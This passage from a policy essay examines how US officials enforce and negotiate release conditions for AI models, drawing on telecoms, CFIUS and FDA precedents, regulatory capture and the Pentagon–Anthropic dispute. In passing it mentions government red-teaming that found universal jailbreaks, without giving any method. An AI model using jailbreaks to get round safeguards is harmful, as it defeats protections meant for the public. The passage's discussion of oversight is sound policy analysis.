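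Officials could address part of this problem with little effort. CAISI could repeat the tests it ran on Fable 5's safeguards in June every few weeks, using an ordinary customer account and without telling Anthropic when. There is no public sign that it does this. Outside researchers could not run similar checks for the Amazon technique without knowing exactly what it is.

### Telecoms licences with security agreements attached

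The United States already has a way to turn a security promise into a binding condition. A telecoms company needs FCC authorisation to carry international traffic. If it has significant foreign owners, the FCC can refer its application to Team Telecom, a group of national security agencies chaired by the Justice Department. The company may then sign a letter of agreement promising specific precautions, and Team Telecom asks the FCC to make the letter a condition of approval. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, filed the *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Authorization and License* in the case of the carrier Marcatel. The signed letter is attached, so anyone can read what the company promised.

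The FCC's *Consent Decree* with Marlink describes how the satellite communications company failed to keep one such promise. In May 2022 Marlink agreed to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before giving any foreign employee access to its US customer records or infrastructure. In May 2024 it sent a notice about several employees, and after making enquiries the department suspected that Marlink had already given some foreign staff access. FCC investigators found that 303 foreign employees had access and that the company had not submitted 186 of them for vetting first.

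Marlink fixed its manual screening procedure, and the department later approved all 186 people. The company paid $175,000, or about $940 per person, and accepted a compliance plan. The condition was easy to check because it required one notice for each named person by a fixed date, but the breach came to light only after the company's own filing, two years into the agreement.

FCC (2026) called this the first time it had enforced a Team Telecom agreement. That is slightly overstated, because Mayer Brown (2026) points to a 2024 penalty against affiliates of Liberty Latin America over similar commitments. The FCC took harsher action in 2021, when it revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's American subsidiary, and an appeals court upheld the decision the following year. Bloomberg Law reported that Team Telecom had urged the revocation partly because the company had not complied with a 2007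 security letter. Few cases of enforcement are known, although the FCC has been referring applications to the security agencies for more than 25 years.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC can issue fines without a jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) explains that the Court ruled this way because an FCC fine does not finally settle what a company owes. A company can refuse to pay and contest the facts when the government sues to collect.

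These agreements can also end through an orderly procedure, which Anthropic's commitments lack. In July 2026 the Justice Department told the FCC that it had terminated a 2018 agreement with the company LB License because the precautions were "no longer warranted". The FCC removed the condition and announced the change in *Section 310(b) Petitions for Declaratory Ruling* (2026).

The telecoms model works because the letter can be attached to a licence. An AI release needs no licence, so a similar agreement with a developer would need some other legal basis.

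### Penalties under foreign investment agreements

Foreign investment law offers a closer model for enforcing such conditions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It often lets a deal proceed on terms set out in a written agreement with the parties. No one needs a licence to own the business, but the statute allows CFIUS to fine a company for breaking the agreement itself, a power the Commerce Department lacks over Anthropic.

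CFIUS issued only two civil penalties from its creation in 1975 to the end of 2022, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement* page. It issued at least seven in the next two years, ranging from $100,000 for a small company that missed a deadline to sell a business to $60 million for T-Mobile. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and had not reported some incidents promptly. CFIUS has since raised the basic maximum to $5 million per violation, and the limit for breaking an agreement can rise further with the value of the deal.

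The largest settlements included more than a fine. One 2024 settlement involved parties that had broken their agreement by failing to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. The foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in that subsidiary, and the parties agreed to pay $18 million. CFIUS could waive part of the payment once they had completed the sale and other corrective steps. A waiver like this gives a company a reason to fix a violation even after officials have caught it.

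CFIUS closes other breaches with a letter that finds a violation but imposes no penalty. It has sent these letters to companies that failed to keep protected information on a separate network and, in one case, to a company that transferred assets to a foreign-controlled company against an order. Most go to first offenders whose breaches were inadvertent and did little harm, and CFIUS can hold a letter against a company that offends again. This seems a sensible way to treat small breaches, and it gives officials an option between ignoring a breach and punishing it.

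Checks by CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, have not kept up with the number of its agreements. Active agreements rose from about five in 2000 to nearly 230 in 2022, according to WTTL, a trade newsletter. A 2024 audit by GAO, which investigates for Congress, found that CFIUS had no documented process for enforcing or reviewing them. At the end of 2024 CFIUS was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions, and officials made 79 site visits that year, Mondaq reports. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists 234 agreements and conditions, 40 site visits and no fines. If every visit went to a different company, the chance of a visit in a given year fell from about one in three to one in six. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, attributes some of the lower figures for 2025 to lapses in government funding. The monitoring budget therefore affects the chance that a breach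 is caught, and companies can follow that budget in the newspapers.

### Which remedies have worked

Conditions that a company must meet before launch have the best record. Officials can see when such a condition is unmet and can enforce it by waiting, so detection and enforcement are both nearly certain. OpenAI quickly met Italy's terms for ChatGPT's return, then fell short on the media campaign due afterwards. In 2022, Congress similarly let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approved a drug. But companies can't report misuse before they have users, and a safeguard that passes a test on release day may fail soon after. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 right up to launch. A remedy can also fail when companies meet a condition in full, as when Haggen went bankrupt after buying stores that Albertsons and Safeway had to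 sell in order to merge.

When permission expires unless the regulator renews it, as with Europe's conditional drug approvals, the company bears the burden of delay. This has limits, since the drug Translarna was still slow to leave the market. Annual renewal would suit AI badly because a model may have a successor within three months.

The company's next release would be a better date for renewal. Officials could check whether a developer had kept its earlier promises each time it brought in a new model, and a breach would then delay a product that matters more than the old one. Telecoms companies already face something similar. Kelley Drye, a law firm, warned carriers that had ignored their commitments that any later application would probably meet much stricter conditions. The US review framework could work like this, since developers return to it with each covered model. But it is voluntary,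 so it would depend on companies continuing to believe that skipping the review is dangerous. Renewal at each release would also give officials a regular opportunity to ask for unrelated favours.

Independent monitors make a breach more likely to be detected but no more likely to be punished. Live Nation had a monitor from 2020, yet in 2024 the Justice Department concluded that it needed to sue. Monitors can also be removed. In one CFIUS case, a company's majority shareholders had all its independent directors removed, which left no one to do the security oversight that the agreement required. The company paid $8.5 million. In September 2026, six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted a weaker form of monitoring in a White House pact that calls for outside evaluation and a board committee to review reports on internal controls. President Trump called the pact "morally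 binding", and no one announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor under the pact could find a serious breach and have no official body to report it to.

Publishing the terms helps most when the public can also see whether the company is following them. One company had promised CFIUS to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website, and any visitor could have noticed when the statement was missing. It paid $990,000 for two lapses, partly because it had not reported them itself. By contrast, no reader of Marlink's agreement could have known which employees had access to its systems. Confidential terms can also work if officials investigate well. CFIUS keeps most of its agreements confidential and has imposed much larger fines than Marlink's.

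Publication can also lead companies to promise less. After the midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Published terms are therefore safer in a binding agreement, where the government can insist on the wording, than in a pledge the company drafts itself.

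Fixed penalties raise q directly. Officials hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use, but a fine lets customers keep using it. In the invented example, suppose officials would ban a popular model only once in twenty times. The expected loss is then $7.5 million, and the developer drops its classifier. If officials would instead impose a $60 million fine eight times in ten, the expected loss is $24 million and the developer keeps the classifier, although the fine is only a fifth of the loss from a ban.

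Most actual penalties have been far too small to deter violations. At the same p and q, SB 53's maximum of $1 million would deter a developer from breaking a condition only if doing so saved less than $400,000, unless a court counted many violations. Live Nation's penalty was trivial compared with its revenue. Dish's $2.2 billion penalty was large enough to matter, but it was attached to a coverage target, so it did not protect competition.

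Commerce could not add fines to Anthropic's commitments by rewriting the letter. Congress would have to authorize them, as it did for foreign investment agreements.

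## Who gains from negotiated conditions: capture and political leverage

When a government and a developer settle release conditions in private, the developer may talk officials into terms that suit it at the public's expense, which is a form of regulatory capture. Officials may also hold up a release to get something unrelated to safety. Precautions against one danger can make the other worse. Wide discretion, for example, helps officials stand up to a powerful company but also makes it easier for them to demand favours from one.

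### Stigler's theory of regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A state can offer an industry four things: money, barriers against new competitors, fixed prices, and measures that suppress competing products or encourage complementary ones. Butter producers, for example, want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers than money, because new firms would enter the market to share a subsidy. Voters put up with this because they cannot vote on every question and have to leave it to representatives with wide discretion.

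George Stigler tested part of his theory of regulation on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Stigler also thought that politics limits what the biggest firms can get, since small firms have more influence in politics than their size would give them in a market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%.

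### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose capture far too readily. For decades, scholars have cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, not how the commission behaved.

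Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, has three parts:

- Regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest.
- It moves toward the interests of the regulated industry.
- The industry intends this and acts to bring it about.

Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where regulation serves the public less well than it could, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer.

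The hard part is deciding what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as the standard. That works for drugs, since the law defines the FDA's purpose. The American review of AI models rests on an executive order, so there is no statute to judge it by.

An advantage for large firms does not prove capture either. The economist Sam Peltzman has pointed out that having to prove a drug safe and effective costs small innovators relatively more than established companies, even if the rule is good for health on balance (Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022)).

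### How far companies shaped the American review

Large developers had better access to the review framework than small ones. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework in August. Stan, citing Semafor, says officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations.

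Excluded developers mainly worry that customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved". A coalition letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and enable regulatory capture. Its 28 signatories ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the right. Neither the letter nor the press reports identify a developer that has lost business this way, so this remains a prediction, but it is a reasonable one because a small company nearing the frontier would have to prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen.

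Companies also helped to write the rules. The June order directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and, as Just Security points out, mentioned no other group. Three of the largest developers commented on a draft, and Anthropic is writing its jailbreak severity scale with other large companies. The benchmark used to decide which models need a review is classified, and there is no public evidence that companies designed it.

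Reviewers also depend on the companies for practical help, such as the experts OpenAI kept in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests and the staff and computing power Anthropic promised. CAISI has a small budget and could hardly do without this help. But testers who rely on a company's engineers may favor the tests those engineers suggest and find it awkward to publish a harsh verdict.

There is also good evidence against capture. Nearly all the burden of the government's actions in June and July fell on the largest developers. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days and OpenAI waited 13 days to sell GPT-5.6 generally, while smaller competitors could release what they liked. Neither company seems to have wanted this, and OpenAI complained publicly. If the industry had captured its regulator, it would presumably have arranged less restrictive conditions.

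The exemption of open models is also the opposite of what Stigler's theory would lead one to expect makers of closed models to seek, since customers can run open models instead of paying for Claude or ChatGPT. Nvidia does gain from the exemption because it sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive had argued for open models. This interest makes Nvidia's influence plausible but doesn't prove it, and officials had their own reasons for the exemption. Nolan reports that some open developers see an advantage in facing fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will choose closed models because the government has reviewed them.

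OpenAI has said it wants mandatory evaluations for companies that develop advanced systems. An executive told Politico that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. Stigler would have read this as an attempt to keep competitors out, but a company sincerely worried about dangerous models would say the same thing.

The record shows that the companies had privileged access and some influence over the rules. It does not show that they moved the terms away from the public interest, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing the terms. Weak capture is likely, since Moss and Carpenter expect to find it almost everywhere.

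### What researchers can measure at the FDA

Researchers know much more about industry's influence on the FDA, largely because the agency publishes its decisions and their dates. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it has promised to review applications by fixed deadlines. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its human drug programme, and the agency renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years.

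In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA economists disputed the data, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. The same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals under the fee system had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. If both findings are right, the system does some harm but benefits the public on balance, which would be weak capture at most.

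Staff movement is also easy to measure. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs in *The BMJ* in 2016. More than half of those who had left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies. The prospect of such jobs may make reviewers reluctant to offend potential employers, or former reviewers may take these jobs because few other employers need their skills. Tracking where people go cannot distinguish these explanations, so comparing the decisions that leavers and stayers made while at the agency would be more informative.

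Researchers could look for signs of capture in AI reviews if the government published the dates of each review, the names of the lead reviewers and what they asked for. It publishes none of these, so researchers would find little evidence even if a review were badly captured.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of officials pressuring an AI developer concerns a government contract. The Pentagon used Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

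On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

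Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August on nearly all its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. In it, the official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very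 close" in their contract talks.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supply chain risk does not require bad intent, and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for people who use deception to subvert a system, and that the majority had stretched it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has an understandable worry that if an open contractual restriction can make a company a security risk, officials can punish a company for its terms of business.

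Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, raises a serious objection in the Pentagon's defense, that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon is entitled to buy from someone else for that reason, as Lin accepted, but forbidding its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to justify.

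On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

The threat, the deadline and the punishment are publicly documented, and only their legality is disputed. But the Pentagon was acting as a customer, and none of this delayed a release. The Pentagon also wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and officials punished Anthropic in February for refusing to remove them. Commerce wanted stronger safeguards in June, when officials took the company's models off the market because they thought the existing ones too weak. The known terms for the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all concern security, and none covers the military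 uses Anthropic had refused.

### A share of chip revenue

In 2025, US officials used export permission to seek money from chipmakers. In April, BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for licences. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down.

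This is the clearest documented case of a condition unrelated to the risk. A payment to the Treasury did not reduce any military advantage the chips would have given China, and if they would have given none, BIS had no security reason to hold them back. The deal was also legally doubtful, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule implementing the arrangement.

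Neither company sued, since both wanted the sales. For newer chips, the administration later used a measure with a firmer legal basis, a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States before going abroad. A developer waiting for permission to release a model is in much the same position as Nvidia was, but there is no public evidence that officials have asked any developer for money. Press reports of a proposed government stake in OpenAI come closest, but Sam Altman denied that any stake was connected to regulation.

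### Fears about political content

Some critics fear that officials will make a model's release depend on its answers about politics. In May, before the June order, Loesel (2026) wrote in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a request for proof of guardrails against cyberweapons could turn into a request to explain why a model's answers conflict with federal policy. He cites China, which required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Over time, regulators there began to withhold approval until a model reflected "core socialist values".

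The Center for American Progress describes other hypothetical abuses. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

The administration's purchasing rules give some basis for the fear of content demands. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not cover what developers sell to anyone else. A content demand made as a condition of release would go much further and would probably violate the First Amendment. It would also be hard to keep secret, because it would have to change the answers millions of people get, and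 researchers could look for the change by asking successive models the same political questions.

### The case for regulation by deal

Officials have negotiated with firms during emergencies before. *Regulation by Deal* (2009), by the law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, describes how the US government handled the 2008 financial crisis through a series of deals with individual firms. In March, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy the failing bank Bear Stearns over a weekend. In September, officials let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan in exchange for nearly 80% of the company.

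The main advantage of deals is speed, since a bank can collapse in days and an ordinary rule takes months or years. Officials can also fit the terms to each case. Commerce used both advantages in June 2026, when it restored Mythos 5 through a list of approved users and Fable 5 through a new classifier. No general rule written in advance would have drawn that distinction, because nobody knew yet what Amazon's researchers would find.

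Negotiation also has disadvantages. In 2008, firms in similar trouble got very different treatment, and nobody could predict from one deal what the next would be. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) found AI companies in the same position in June 2026, when they had to navigate officials' personalities as much as their policies. Commerce, the Treasury and the national cyber director were all involved in the Anthropic dispute, and Treasury Secretary Bessent and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about who should lead. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. That is sensible advice for a client, and it suggests that access to officials matters.

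Courts can do little about such deals afterwards. Starr, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the rescue. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to take the shares but awarded no damages, because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. In 2017 an appeals court threw out that ruling because Starr had no right to bring the claim.

The need for speed justifies a deal only while the emergency lasts. Once the models were back on sale, Commerce could have published its terms with Anthropic in July without delaying anything.

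### Which protections address which danger

| Protection | Against industry shaping the terms | Against officials' unrelated demands |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms | Strong, because competitors and researchers can look for favours | Strong, unless officials make the demand orally |
| Written reasons | Moderate, since officials rarely have to explain leniency | Strong, because each term needs a link to a risk |
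| Court review | Weak, because a company content with its terms will not sue | Strong if the company dares to sue and judges do not simply defer |
| Equal terms | Mixed, because equal costs weigh more on small firms | Strong, because a demand on one company stands out |

Publishing the conditions helps against both capture and political leverage, but it can miss demands made in meetings, as Hegseth's February ultimatum was. The public has a reliable account of that ultimatum because Anthropic's head of policy described it in the lawsuit and the government did not dispute her version. Officials could record their contacts with developers and publish the log after the model's release, much as the Tunney Act makes companies disclose their contacts with the government over merger settlements.

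Reasons are most useful if officials write them down when they make the decision. Judge Lin could see that the Pentagon's case was weak because its memo came late and its emails contradicted it. Commerce gave Anthropic a general reason in June, and the White House gave OpenAI none in any public document, so a judge would have had much less evidence to examine.

Court review depends on someone having a motive to sue. Anthropic had one in February, when the Pentagon's designation threatened much of its business. Nvidia had none, and a developer that gets a lenient review has none either. Leniency would hurt competitors and the public, but Starr's experience suggests that courts may turn them away. Even when a company has a strong motive to sue, the court may be reluctant to second-guess national security officials. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly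 because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Equal terms would have made the order against Anthropic harder to impose, because officials would have had to test competing models for the same weakness. But a uniform duty to accept testing or staff a reporting desk costs a small company proportionately more, as Peltzman's point about drugs implies. The June order largely avoids this problem by covering only the most capable models, so small developers have no duties under it until they build one. Officials could remove much of the remaining disadvantage by giving the document they showed the largest companies in August to any developer that asks for it.
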